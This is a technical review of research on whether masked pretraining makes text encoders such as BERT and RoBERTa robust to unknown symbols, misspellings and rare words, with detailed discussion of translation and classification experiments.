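# Robustness of pretrained encoders to rare, unknown or corrupted input tokens

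## How masked pretraining works and why it might make encoders robust

Masked pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data by hiding part of each input and teaching the network to predict the hidden part from the rest. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used it to train a text encoder that set new records on eleven language tasks, and the method has since spread to images, video and other kinds of data. An encoder is a network that turns an input sequence into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each element, each computed from the whole sequence. Other components then use the vectors to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, find an answer in a passage, translate a sentence or flag abuse.

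Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on books and English Wikipedia, which are mostly edited prose. In use, such encoders receive messier text, which can contain typos, newly coined words, odd symbols and words disguised on purpose. An encoder is robust if the systems built on it lose little accuracy on this kind of input. Masked pretraining might make encoders robust because it trains them to fill gaps in text billions of times. Whether it is reasonable to expect this depends on some details of the procedure, including the units in which an encoder receives text.

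### Tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, each of which is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte; in an image encoder it is a small patch of the picture. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. If those were all whole words, most surnames, technical terms and misspellings would be missing from it. The tokenizer would have to replace each of them with the unknown symbol, a single token for anything the vocabulary cannot represent, so a surname and a misspelled verb would enter the encoder as the same token.

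Subword tokenizers, including BERT's, avoid most of this loss by keeping frequent words whole and splitting the others into pieces from the vocabulary, down to single letters where necessary. In *BERTwich*, Srivastava and Chiang (2023) give an example with a typing error. BERT's tokenizer turns "I am a student" into four tokens, one per word. When the last word is mistyped as "studebt", the tokenizer splits it into three tokens: "stud", "eb" and "t".

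This split produces no unknown symbol, which is used only for characters missing from the vocabulary, such as a new emoji or a letter from another script. But the three pieces, "stud", "eb" and "t", have almost nothing to do with students. "Stud" is an English word with other meanings, and "eb" and "t" mean almost nothing. Srivastava and Chiang attribute the damage to splitting a word into too many short pieces and to replacing its proper token with others that may change the meaning of the sentence. They also found that BERT's vectors for words lie very far from its vectors for noisy versions of the same words.

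A misspelled word usually reaches the encoder as a string of valid but misleading tokens. Those tokens depend on the tokenizer, which *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) identifies as the source of much of the difference in how models respond to character errors.

### BERT's masking procedure

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, engineers add a small output layer to the encoder and train the whole network further on labelled examples of one task, such as sentences marked as positive or negative. Fine-tuning takes much less computation. Devlin and colleagues needed four days on specialised chips to pretrain each model, and at most an hour on a single such device to repeat any of the fine-tuning results.

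For a text of 200 tokens, one step of masked pretraining goes as follows (the counts are averages):

1. The program picks 15% of the positions at random, which makes 30 tokens to predict.
2. At 24 of the 30 positions (80%) it puts the mask symbol, a placeholder that stands where a token has been hidden. At 3 positions (10%) it puts a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. At the last 3 it leaves the original token in place.
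3. The encoder computes a vector for each of the 200 positions.
4. At the 30 chosen positions, an output layer turns the vector into a probability for every entry of the vocabulary.
5. The program adjusts the network's parameters so that the original tokens receive higher probabilities.

Devlin and colleagues illustrate step 2 with the sentence "my dog is hairy". If the program picks the last word, the encoder receives "my dog is" followed by the mask symbol in eight cases out of ten, "my dog is apple" in one, and the unchanged sentence in one. It has to predict "hairy" in every case.

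The quantity that training reduces, the loss, has a simple form. Let $x$ be the original text, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one and $M$ the set of chosen positions. Let $h_i$ be the encoder's vector at position $i$, and $e_v$ a vector that the model stores for each entry $v$ of the vocabulary $V$. Then

$$p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{\exp(e_{x_i}^{\top} h_i)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(e_v^{\top} h_i)}, \qquad L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

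The first expression gives the original token a high probability if its stored vector matches $h_i$ better than the other entries do. The second sums the penalties over the chosen positions. The penalty is about 0.1 if the right token has a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if it has a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it has a probability of 0.01.

The loss covers only the 30 chosen positions, and the other 170 tokens serve as context. BERT differs in this from the older denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its entire input from a damaged copy. The program also picks tokens without regard to word boundaries, so it may hide one piece of a long word and leave the others visible.

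Devlin and colleagues devised the 80/10/10 split to reduce a mismatch between pretraining, where the mask symbol is common, and fine-tuning, where it never occurs. They did not intend it to prepare BERT for errors. The split made little difference to fine-tuned accuracy on clean text. On MNLI, which tests whether a system can judge if one sentence follows from another, BERT reached 84.2% with the standard split, 84.3% with mask symbols alone and 83.6% with random tokens alone. The gap between the standard split and mask symbols alone was larger when they froze the encoder and used its vectors to find names in text, with scores of 94.9 and 94.0 respectively.

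Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that large models did better with 40% of tokens masked than with 15%, and that the 80/10/10 split usually gave worse results than mask symbols alone. They also separately varied the share of tokens they corrupted and the share the model had to predict. With 40% for both, accuracy on MNLI was 84.5%. With 40% predicted and only 5% corrupted, it rose to 86.9%. On clean text, the benefit of masked pretraining therefore seems to come from the number of predictions, while the corruption seems to reduce accuracy. They did not test whether corruption has a net benefit on damaged text.

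### The robustness hypothesis

The idea that training on damaged input makes a network robust is older than BERT. In 2008, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues proposed in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* to make learned representations "robust to partial corruption of the input pattern". Clinchant, Jung and Nikoulina (2019) conjectured in *On the use of BERT for Neural Machine Translation* that, because BERT models learn to predict missing tokens from context, their representations "may also be more robust to missing tokens or noisy inputs". They tested this on a translation system, with a disappointing result for unknown symbols. Others have taken the benefit for granted. For example, *DialogVED* (2022), a model that generates replies in conversation, masks part of its context in pretraining with robustness to noise as a stated aim.

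There is a decent case that masked pretraining makes encoders robust. To predict a hidden word, the encoder has to gather evidence from the words around it, and an encoder that spreads its evidence over the sentence should be less affected when one word is corrupted. The random tokens strengthen the case because the input doesn't mark which visible tokens are false. Devlin and colleagues argue that this forces the encoder to keep a contextual representation of every token, including those it will never have to predict. Random tokens make up only 1.5% of the input, but over a million steps of 128,000 tokens each, BERT's pretraining may have included as many as 1.9 billion of them.

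The main reason to doubt that masked pretraining makes encoders robust is that it marks most hidden tokens as missing. To cope with "I am a studebt", an encoder has to give little weight to "stud", "eb" and "t" and work out what the word should have been. The mask symbol makes the first step trivial because it always means the same thing and carries no false evidence, but a typing error in real text has no such mark. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a related result for language models trained with many passes over a limited amount of text. Replacing 15% of the tokens at random lowered the loss to 3.841, while masking 15% lowered it only to 3.910. The paper proposes that this is because a model must use context to identify a random token as wrong, whereas a mask symbol marks the gap. This explanation is plausible, but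 the difference in loss is small and the comparison did not involve misspelled text.

Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, give more direct evidence that encoders treat the mask symbol differently from ordinary tokens. They ran RoBERTa, a successor of BERT with more pretraining data, twice over the same 5 million tokens, once with 15% of them masked and once with the text intact. For each layer, they counted how many independent directions were needed to account for 90% of the variation among the 768-dimensional token vectors. The intact text generally needed fewer directions than the masked text, and the gap was wider in the deeper layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that the encoder reserves some of its dimensions for mask symbols and leaves them unused when the input has none. They add that even with the 80/10/10 split, ordinary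 tokens receive little training signal.

If that is right, an encoder may not use part of what it learns about filling gaps when it reads a sentence with a typing error, because the sentence has no mask symbol to trigger it. This is an inference from the result of Meng and colleagues, who measured accuracy on standard benchmarks and did not damage the input.

Masking differs from real errors in two further ways that get less attention. First, BERT's procedure replaces one token with one token, so the text's length and the positions of the other tokens stay the same, whereas the misspelling "studebt" puts three tokens where one belongs. Second, context often isn't enough to identify the corrupted word. Thousands of words could complete "I am a", so an encoder couldn't single out "student" from context alone, however much it had practised filling gaps. A human reader recovers the word from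 the letters that survive. Masked pretraining does little to teach an encoder this skill unless the training text happens to contain misspellings, in which case the benefit comes from the data rather than the masking.

### Kinds of damaged input

"Noisy text" covers several conditions that call for different abilities, and an encoder can handle one of them and fail at another.

A rare token, or a rare word that the tokenizer has split into pieces, is correct text, so the encoder should use it rather than discount it. But the encoder has seen it so rarely in pretraining that its vector may carry little of the meaning. An unknown symbol replaces the original text before the encoder receives the input, so the encoder can rely only on context. This makes the unknown symbol the closest thing in real use to a mask symbol, but the two have different stored vectors, so training on one may not carry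 over to the other.

Accidental corruption, such as typing errors and the mistakes of programs that transcribe speech or scanned pages, usually leaves part of the word intact. Researchers often produce such errors artificially by swapping, inserting, deleting or replacing letters at random. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) distinguish these synthetic misspellings from natural ones found in real text, and from a hybrid kind in which a program inserts errors from a list of mistakes that people have made. The distinction matters when interpreting results because experimenters choose the rate of synthetic errors, and a severe test, such as one with a typing error in every word, can be unlike ordinary text.

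Sperduti and Moreo also separate unintentional misspellings from intentional ones. Some intentional ones are harmless, as when a writer stretches "wow" to a dozen letters for emphasis. Others are meant to get a word past a spam filter or a moderation system. These can overlap with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input that someone chooses because they make a particular model err. If a classifier gets 95 out of 100 misspelled versions of a message right, it handles accidental errors well, but an attacker who can try all 100 versions needs only one of the five it gets wrong.

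Under a distribution shift in topic or style, every word may be correct and common, but the text comes from a different source than the training data, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives reviews of kitchen equipment. Gap-filling has no obvious bearing on this case, though the breadth of the pretraining text does. Dialect falls between damaged text and a shift in topic or style. Srivastava and Chiang tested German encoders on Swiss German, in which "Ist es heute bewölkt?" ("Is it cloudy today?") becomes "Isch hüt bewöukt?". A Swiss reader sees no error in this, but a tokenizer built for standard German will cut the words much as it cuts misspelled ones.

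### Measures of robustness

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, the accuracy on clean input minus the accuracy on corrupted input. Relative accuracy loss divides that drop by the clean accuracy, and so gives the share of the original accuracy that the corruption destroys. The two can rank a pair of models in opposite ways, as these invented numbers show:

| | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative accuracy loss |
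|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% |
| Model B | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% |

Model B loses fewer points, but model A loses a smaller share of its original score. A is probably the better choice for messy text, since the third column shows that it is right more often on corrupted input. But that advantage is not evidence of robustness, because A was far ahead to begin with. Clinchant and colleagues raise this problem for translation, noting that a model that is better overall tends to score better on noisy text too.

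Neither measure corrects for guessing. On a task with two equally common answers, a model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 50% has lost all of its advantage over guessing, but its relative accuracy loss is only 17%.

### Rival training objectives

An encoder with masked pretraining may be robust because of the amount or kind of text it learned from, its tokenizer, or its fine-tuning, rather than the masking. Noise augmentation, which adds artificially corrupted examples to the training data, can also help an encoder however it was pretrained. Attributing robustness to masking therefore requires a comparison with encoders pretrained in other ways. Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe most of the alternatives in *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

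- Causal pretraining trains a model to predict each token from the tokens before it. The input contains no mask symbols, and every token except the first is a target.
- Permuted language modelling also predicts tokens one after another, but in a shuffled order, so that the context for a prediction can lie on both sides. The tokens themselves keep their places in the text.
- Replaced-token detection, the method of the encoder ELECTRA, begins with a small masked model that fills gaps with plausible words. The main network then learns to say, for every token, whether it is original or a substitute.
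- Denoising pretraining, as in the model BART, damages text in several ways, including deletion of tokens and reordering of sentences, and trains an encoder together with a text generator to restore the original. The related model T5 hides whole spans of text and generates only the missing parts.
- Contrastive training brings the vectors of matching inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart. If the matching inputs are a clean sentence and a misspelled copy, it trains robustness to misspelling directly.

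Replaced-token detection is the most interesting alternative to masking here because it trains the encoder to spot unmarked wrong tokens, a skill that the mask symbol makes unnecessary. The substitutes are still well-formed tokens that fit the context, so the training is closer to a test with swapped words than to one with typing errors.

Comparisons between published models rarely isolate the effect of the training objective. Devlin and colleagues built BERT to resemble GPT, OpenAI's causal model from the same year, and made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT. But GPT was trained on 800 million words of books, while BERT was trained on the same books plus 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and processed four times as many words at each training step.

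## An unknown symbol in the input of a translation system

Clinchant and colleagues tested the robustness hypothesis on translation from English into German. Their kind of translation system adds a decoder to the encoder, which writes the German sentence one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors for the English sentence at each step. Engineers normally train both parts together on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. BERT has the same architecture as the encoder, so engineers can pretrain the encoder on English text alone and then train the whole system as usual.

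### Pretraining with the unknown symbol

Clinchant and colleagues kept most of BERT's masking procedure but replaced the mask symbol with the unknown symbol. They hoped that the encoder would learn a representation of unknown tokens that the translation system could use. If they also kept the 80/10/10 split, about one token in eight was an unknown symbol, and the encoder would have processed it about 1.5 billion times over up to 200,000 steps of 64,000 tokens each. That much training gave the hypothesis a good chance to succeed. The usual objection, that the mask and unknown symbols have different stored vectors, doesn't apply here.

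They also made two smaller changes. They chose which tokens to hide based on token frequency rather than uniformly, and they dropped BERT's second pretraining task, in which the model judges whether two sentences are consecutive. Without that task, any effect on the encoder comes from masking alone.

They pretrained separate encoders on three collections of English text:

- the English half of the parallel corpus, with 4.5 million lines and 104 million tokens;
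- English Wikipedia, with 72 million lines and 2.1 billion tokens;
- a mixture of news, discussions of news and general web text, with 210 million lines and 3.7 billion tokens.

The first dataset is the most useful for identifying the cause of any advantage from pretraining. It contains no text that an ordinary translation system isn't also trained on, so any advantage must come from the masking or the additional training time, not from additional data.

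The systems used a pretrained encoder in three ways. In the fine-tuned systems, the translation encoder started with the pretrained parameters, which were then adjusted by training on the parallel corpus. In the frozen system, the encoder's pretrained parameters stayed fixed and only the rest of the system was trained. In the third design, the pretrained encoder supplied the embeddings, the vectors that a translation encoder receives as input, which increased the encoder from 6 layers to 12. The baseline was a system of the same type with no pretraining.

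On clean news text, the baseline scored 27.3 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those of a human reference. The fine-tuned systems scored between 27.7 and 27.9, and the system with pretrained embeddings scored 27.7. Freezing the encoder lowered the score to 23.6. Clinchant and colleagues concluded that a translation encoder has to represent information about the target language as well as the source sentence, and pretraining only on English does not provide information about the target language.

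### Five kinds of noise

The robustness test uses five damaged versions of the same 3,003 news sentences. One version has an unknown symbol at the start of each sentence, and another has it at the end, before the final punctuation mark. Of the other three, one has swapped characters, one has randomly inserted or deleted characters, and one has words in capitals.

For the two versions with an unknown symbol, the German reference also contains that symbol. The correct output copies the symbol and translates the rest of the sentence as before.

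Clinchant and colleagues modelled the typing errors on *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), which added artificial errors to the training data and tested on natural misspellings. This noise augmentation helped considerably where misspellings were frequent. They wanted to know if a better encoder could provide such robustness without noisy training data.

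A higher score on damaged text would not settle this, since the pretrained systems also translate clean text slightly better than the baseline. Clinchant and colleagues considered measuring how clean and noisy scores correlate across many systems, but they had too few systems for that. Instead they compared each system with itself, one sentence at a time. For a translation system $m$, a kind of noise $n$, a sentence $s$ and its reference translation $r$, they defined

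$$\Delta(\mathrm{chrF})(m,n,s) = \mathrm{chrF}(m(n(s)),\, r) - \mathrm{chrF}(m(s),\, r).$$

The chrF score measures the overlap of short character sequences between a translation and the reference. It was chosen because it agrees well with human judgements of single sentences, whereas BLEU is meant for whole test sets. If a system scores 60 on a clean sentence and 45 on the damaged version, its Δ(chrF) is −15. Harmful noise gives negative values, and a robust system has values near zero.

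Sentence-level scores also show how a loss in quality is spread across translations. A three-point drop in BLEU may mean that every translation became a little worse, or that most were unchanged and a few were ruined. These failures are very different for a user, and we can distinguish them by looking at the distribution of Δ(chrF) rather than only its mean.

### Results on damaged text

The BLEU scores reported by Clinchant and colleagues are below, with the change from each system's clean score in brackets. They reported no noisy scores for the frozen system.

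| System | Clean | Unknown symbol at start | Unknown symbol at end | Swapped characters | Inserted or deleted characters | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.3 | 24.8 (−2.5) | 24.4 (−2.9) | 24.2 (−3.1) | 24.7 (−2.6) | 23.5 (−3.8) |
| Parallel corpus, fine-tuned | 27.7 | 24.9 (−2.8) | 22.9 (−4.8) | 24.4 (−3.3) | 25.2 (−2.5) | 24.5 (−3.2) |
| Wikipedia, fine-tuned | 27.7 | 25.8 (−1.9) | 24.9 (−2.8) | 24.4 (−3.3) | 24.9 (−2.8) | 24.4 (−3.3) |
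| News, fine-tuned | 27.9 | 24.9 (−3.0) | 24.9 (−3.0) | 24.5 (−3.4) | 25.3 (−2.6) | 24.5 (−3.4) |
| News, as embeddings | 27.7 | 24.7 (−3.0) | 24.8 (−2.9) | 24.6 (−3.1) | 25.3 (−2.4) | 24.2 (−3.5) |

The pretrained systems score higher than the baseline in 18 of 20 comparisons, but they have little advantage in how much noise lowers their scores. A pretrained system loses less than the baseline in only 8 of the 20, and four of those are the tests with capitals. Averaged over the five kinds of noise, the baseline loses 3.0 points, and the pretrained systems lose between 2.8 and 3.3.

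The system pretrained on Wikipedia lost less than the baseline when the unknown symbol came first (1.9 points against 2.5). The system pretrained on the parallel corpus lost much more than the baseline when the symbol came last (4.8 points against 2.9). The second result counts against the hypothesis because that comparison tests masking without additional data. The other differences are a few tenths of a point and could easily be due to chance.

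Pretraining had its best results on capitals. All four pretrained systems, including the one that had seen no additional text, lost 0.3 to 0.6 points less than the baseline.

Clinchant and colleagues describe their Δ(chrF) results for swapped characters, inserted or deleted characters, and capitals in two ways that appear to conflict. In the text, they write that the pretrained systems have a "slightly lower" Δ(chrF). By their formula, a lower value is more negative, which would mean that pretraining made the systems more fragile. In the figure caption, however, they call the same systems slightly better. By "lower" they almost certainly meant a smaller drop, since the text contrasts this result with the disappointing one for unknown symbols, where the caption describes the pretrained systems as similar to the baseline or worse.

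On that reading, masked pretraining did not really help with unknown symbols and helped slightly with character noise. The drops in BLEU support the slight benefit only for capitals. When characters were swapped, every pretrained system lost at least as much BLEU as the baseline. Clinchant and colleagues concluded that they had no clear evidence of greater robustness.

In one example from the baseline system, the source sentence is a remark about home cooking followed by the words "said Proctor". Without the unknown symbol, the system translates all of it into reasonable German. With one unknown symbol in front of the same sentence, the system copies the symbol and the whole remark, more than twenty words of English, and translates only the last two words, as "sagte Proktor". Clinchant and colleagues suggest that the symbol disrupts the decoder and the attention mechanism, the part of the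 network that determines which positions to draw on. They don't investigate further, but the output looks as if the system had switched from translating to copying and stayed there.

### Pretraining as a better starting point

Masked pretraining did help translation in other ways. Clinchant and colleagues repeated the experiment with two much smaller parallel corpora, one English-German and one English-Russian, from a series of translation competitions called IWSLT. Each had about 200,000 sentence pairs. Pretraining raised the best score from 26.4 to 27.7 for German and from 16.3 to 18.1 for Russian, gains of 1.3 and 1.8 points. With the big corpus, the best gain on the clean news sentences above was 0.6 points, though it reached 1.3 on one of the other test sets.

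The larger of their two network designs diverged when trained on so little data without a pretrained encoder, but trained normally with one. The source of the pretraining text made little difference here. An encoder pretrained on 13.8 million tokens of IWSLT text did about as well as those pretrained on billions of tokens of Wikipedia or news.

These results come from clean text, so they don't measure robustness directly. But they suggest that pretraining gave the encoder a better starting point, which matters most when the parallel corpus is small. If so, the systems handled damaged text a little better because they handled all text a little better. Clinchant and colleagues favour this explanation, and add that masked pretraining may have more potential than their systems exploited.

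### Later translation systems

Translation systems have since become much more robust to typing errors, and masked pretraining doesn't seem to be the reason. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four kinds of system. OPUS models are small systems trained from scratch on one language pair, much like the baseline above. NLLB is a larger encoder-decoder system that covers 202 languages. Tower is a translation model adapted from Llama 2, a causally pretrained language model. GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI model whose architecture and training data are not public.

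Peters and Martins damaged between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set and fitted a line to the loss in quality. They measured quality with COMET, a neural network that scores a translation against the source and a reference. The slope of the line estimates how many COMET points a system would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results for translation from English into French with swapped characters:

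| System | COMET on clean text | Estimated change with an error in every word |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 |

On clean text, the four systems score within 1.1 points of each other. They differ so much on damaged text that separating robustness from general quality, which was difficult for Clinchant and colleagues, is hardly a problem here.

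None of the three open systems uses a technique designed for robustness. Size and the number of languages don't explain the results either. Peters and Martins found that M2M, a multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size was almost as robust as the full-sized one. They do not determine the cause. Tower's performance shows that a translation system can be fairly robust to typing errors without masked pretraining. Peters and Martins did not test unknown symbols, so it is unclear whether the home-cooking failure persists.

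### Filling a gap and copying a symbol

Clinchant and colleagues trained and tested the encoder on the same unknown symbol, so a mismatch between symbols cannot explain their result. There must be another reason why so much exposure to the symbol helped so little.

One possible explanation is that the encoder learned the wrong response. In pretraining, an unknown symbol replaces a word that the encoder has to predict. In the test, the symbol is added to a complete sentence, so there is no missing word. An encoder that had learned its pretraining task perfectly would still treat the symbol as a hidden word and produce a vector that represents its best prediction, which would make the symbol harder to copy. This might be why the system pretrained on the parallel corpus did so badly with a symbol at the end of the sentence, though it doesn't explain why the Wikipedia system did well with one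 at the start.

So the test departs from their original hypothesis, which concerned missing tokens and noisy inputs. A closer test would have replaced a word with the unknown symbol and checked whether the rest of the sentence was still translated correctly. Masked pretraining may well do better on that test.

The decoder may also cause the failure. It had no pretraining and learned to use the encoder's vectors from the parallel corpus. Unknown symbols were presumably very rare in that corpus, since the tokenizer can build almost any English word from pieces. The decoder therefore had little opportunity to learn how to use the encoder's representation of an unknown symbol, however good that representation is. The English words copied into the German sentence in the example also suggest a decoder failure, because the decoder writes the output.

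### The cost of the mask symbol

Most encoders are pretrained with a mask symbol that never appears in real input, a further handicap that Clinchant and colleagues avoided. Several experiments, all on clean text, have measured how much this mismatch matters.

The paper that introduced replaced-token detection, *ELECTRA* (2020), contains a series of intermediate designs between BERT and the new method. In one of them, called Replace MLM, a small masked model fills each gap with a plausible word, and the main network has to predict the original word at those positions. This is BERT's task without the mask symbol. On GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, the average scores were:

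| Pretraining | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| BERT | 82.2 |
| Replace MLM: no mask symbols, predictions at 15% of positions | 82.4 |
| All-Tokens MLM: no mask symbols, predictions at every position | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA with a loss at 15% of positions | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA | 85.0 |

Removing the mask symbol added 0.2 points, and making predictions at every position added another 1.9. The BERT model in this comparison already used the 80/10/10 split, and the paper concludes that the split does not fully solve the mismatch. That may be true, but a gap of 0.2 points is weak evidence for it. The results more strongly support the conclusion that, for clean text, the mismatch matters much less than the number of predictions.

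Meng and colleagues found a larger drawback. Their measurements on RoBERTa suggest that the encoder reserves some of its dimensions for mask symbols, and they give a theoretical argument that this has to happen. Let $H_M^l$ be the matrix whose rows are the encoder's vectors at layer $l$ for each mask symbol in the training text, and let $H_R^l$ be the corresponding matrix for ordinary tokens.

1. At the input, all mask symbols share one stored vector, and their rows differ only by a vector that encodes the position. Position vectors vary along few independent directions, so $H_M^0$ has a low rank (the number of independent directions that its rows span).
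2. At the last layer $L$, the same rows must yield a suitable probability distribution for every gap in the text. Natural language is so varied that this takes many independent directions, so $H_M^L$ must have a high rank.
3. Mask symbols therefore have to gain directions on the way up. They do so through attention, which computes new vectors as weighted averages over the sequence.
4. Suppose that every direction used by mask symbols were also one used by ordinary tokens, so that $H_M^l = U H_R^l$ for some matrix $U$. Meng and colleagues show that repeated averaging would then make the rows of $H_R^l$ more and more alike, until they spanned a single direction. The rows of $H_M^l$ would collapse with them, which contradicts step 2.

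At some layer, mask symbols must therefore use directions that ordinary tokens do not. The proof covers only attention, but every real encoder also has feed-forward layers and connections that carry each vector past a layer unchanged. Those connections should work against the collapse in step 4, so the measurements on RoBERTa are better evidence than the theorem.

Meng and colleagues then built an encoder, MAE-LM, that never receives a mask symbol. In pretraining, the program deletes the hidden tokens from the encoder's input. A small auxiliary network receives the resulting vectors, with mask symbols inserted at the gaps, and predicts the missing words. Engineers discard this network after pretraining. MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on GLUE, against 85.2 for a RoBERTa model that Meng and colleagues pretrained on the same data. Adding the auxiliary network but keeping mask symbols in the encoder's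 input gave 85.1, so the network was not the cause of the gain. MAE-LM's vectors for ordinary text also varied along more directions than RoBERTa's, even after fine-tuning on MNLI, so fine-tuning did not fully free the directions that RoBERTa had used for mask symbols.

Their variant most relevant to robustness on messy text replaced every mask symbol with a random word from the vocabulary. This removes the mismatch entirely and makes the encoder handle unmarked errors. This variant scored 85.1, no better than ordinary masking. Meng and colleagues explain that random words spoil the context the encoder learns from, which cancels the benefit of removing the mask symbol. The same trade-off could explain why the Replace MLM model gained so little in the ELECTRA experiments, where the false words were plausible.

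Wettig and colleagues tested smaller proportions of random tokens. Their baseline model had 40% of its tokens masked, and they compared it with one that had 35% masked and another 5% replaced with random tokens. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%, while scores on the four other tasks fell by between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The pretraining loss was slightly higher at random tokens than at mask symbols. They attribute this to the model having to decide whether each token is genuine and having to keep its predictions the same despite large changes in the input vectors.

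An encoder needs both of those abilities to handle corrupted text, so random replacement seems to train something useful for robustness, though it slightly lowers the clean-text scores by which researchers choose pretraining methods. That drop may depend on the setting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, random replacement improved language models trained repeatedly on limited text, and replacing only 5% of tokens lowered the loss to 3.912, about as far as masking 15% did. None of these experiments corrupted the test input, so the benefit for corrupted text remains a guess.

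Some visual evidence also suggests that a mask symbol is easy to recognise. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining Objectives for Machine Translation* (2021) plots the vectors that differently pretrained encoders assign to tokens. Masked and original tokens form sharply separate clusters. With replaced-token detection, genuine and substituted tokens separate less than with masks, and most clearly at the fourth layer. In a model pretrained on shuffled text, misplaced tokens form separate clusters only in later layers, and most of the tokens in these clusters are punctuation marks, which are presumably the easiest to notice in the wrong place. An encoder can apparently learn to detect errors that aren't marked by a special symbol, but this takes more layers and works best when the errors are obvious.

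### Fine-tuning with masks

Fine-tuning may also erase whatever the encoder has learned about placeholders, because it adjusts all the parameters to complete sentences and nothing in that training rewards keeping an unused ability. Wettig and colleagues pretrained a model with 80% of its tokens masked, so it had never been trained on nearly complete sentences. After fine-tuning, it still reached 80.8% on MNLI, compared with 84.2% for a model pretrained with the usual 15% masked. If fine-tuning can adapt an encoder to complete text that quickly, it can probably also make the encoder worse at handling gaps.

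*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) provides the best evidence that this happens. The paper is about explaining a classifier's decisions. A common way to check whether certain words mattered to a decision is to mask them and see if accuracy falls. This check is valid only if the classifier can handle masked input. Otherwise, accuracy may fall because the masks themselves are unusual input.

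They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, first in the ordinary way and then with a method that they call masked fine-tuning. In masked fine-tuning, half of the examples in each batch stay intact. For each of the others, the program draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The label stays the same. (Random masking also serves as a defence against attackers who swap words.)

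In the first of two checks, they masked the entire input, so that a classifier could learn nothing from a text except its length. A classifier should then do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning, but reached it after masked fine-tuning, without losing accuracy on intact text.

The second check was a statistical test that compares a model's internal vectors for an input with those for reference data and flags the input if its vectors are too different. Madsen and colleagues applied it while masking more and more of the words that various explanation methods had picked out as important. Masked inputs consistently passed the test as in-distribution only after masked fine-tuning.

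An exception supports the idea that fine-tuning makes the encoder forget the mask symbol. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, masked inputs passed the test even after ordinary fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had less opportunity to forget the symbol because the training set is fairly small, with 7,542 examples.

Forgetting is probably not the only cause. RoBERTa's pretraining masked only 15% of tokens, so the model had never learned to handle text made up entirely of mask symbols, and the first check would have been hard for it even if it had forgotten nothing. With masked fine-tuning, the models needed about twice as many passes over the training data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on some artificial reasoning tasks.

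Still, RoBERTa had seen the mask symbol throughout pretraining, and after ordinary fine-tuning it no longer handled the symbol reliably. The encoders of Clinchant and colleagues were retrained for much longer, on 4.5 million sentence pairs. Only the frozen encoder kept exactly what it had learned about the unknown symbol in pretraining, so its scores on noisy input would have helped to separate forgetting from the other explanations. The translation counterpart of masked fine-tuning would be to put unknown symbols into some of the parallel sentences, in both languages. That might well fix the copying failure, but the improvement would then come from noise augmentation, which could also be used on a system without any pretraining.

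## Rare words that the encoder has seldom seen

An encoder may have learned very little about a rare word, even when the word appears in the input complete and correctly spelled rather than replaced by an unknown symbol. Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Rare Words*, gave BERT short sentences to complete. Its most probable words after "A lime is a" were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit", but after "A kumquat is a" they were "noun", "horse" and "dog".

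### Why pretraining teaches little about rare words

BERT's pretraining made roughly 40 passes over its text. A word that occurs ten times in the text therefore came up about 400 times, always in the same ten sentences. At BERT's masking rate of 15%, it was a prediction target about 60 times, whereas causal pretraining would have made it a target nearly every time. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, because training also adjusts the vector of a visible word when that word helps to predict a hidden neighbour. Having only ten sentences to learn from is a more serious problem, and it affects every training objective.

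Few rare words have their own entry in BERT's vocabulary. The tokenizer splits "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle", which get their vectors mainly from the many other words that contain them. Only the few sentences about unicycles can teach the encoder what the four pieces mean together, and masking makes poor use of those sentences. If pretraining selects each piece for prediction with a probability of 15%, it selects at least one of the four in 48% of the times it processes the word, but all four only about once in 2,000 times. So when the encoder has to predict part of "unicycle", it can almost always see some of the other pieces, and it can often complete the word from its spelling without learning what it means.

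### The WNLaMPro test

Schick and Schütze built a test called WNLaMPro to measure how well a pretrained model understands individual words without any fine-tuning. Its entries come from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. Each entry has a keyword, a relation and a set of acceptable answers. The keyword goes into several sentence patterns for that relation, each with a gap for the model to fill.

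| Relation | Example prompt | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "new is the opposite of __" | old |
| Broader term | "a lingonberry is a __" | fruit, bush, berry and others |
| Related term (one that shares a broader term) | "samosa and __" | pizza, sandwich, salad and others |
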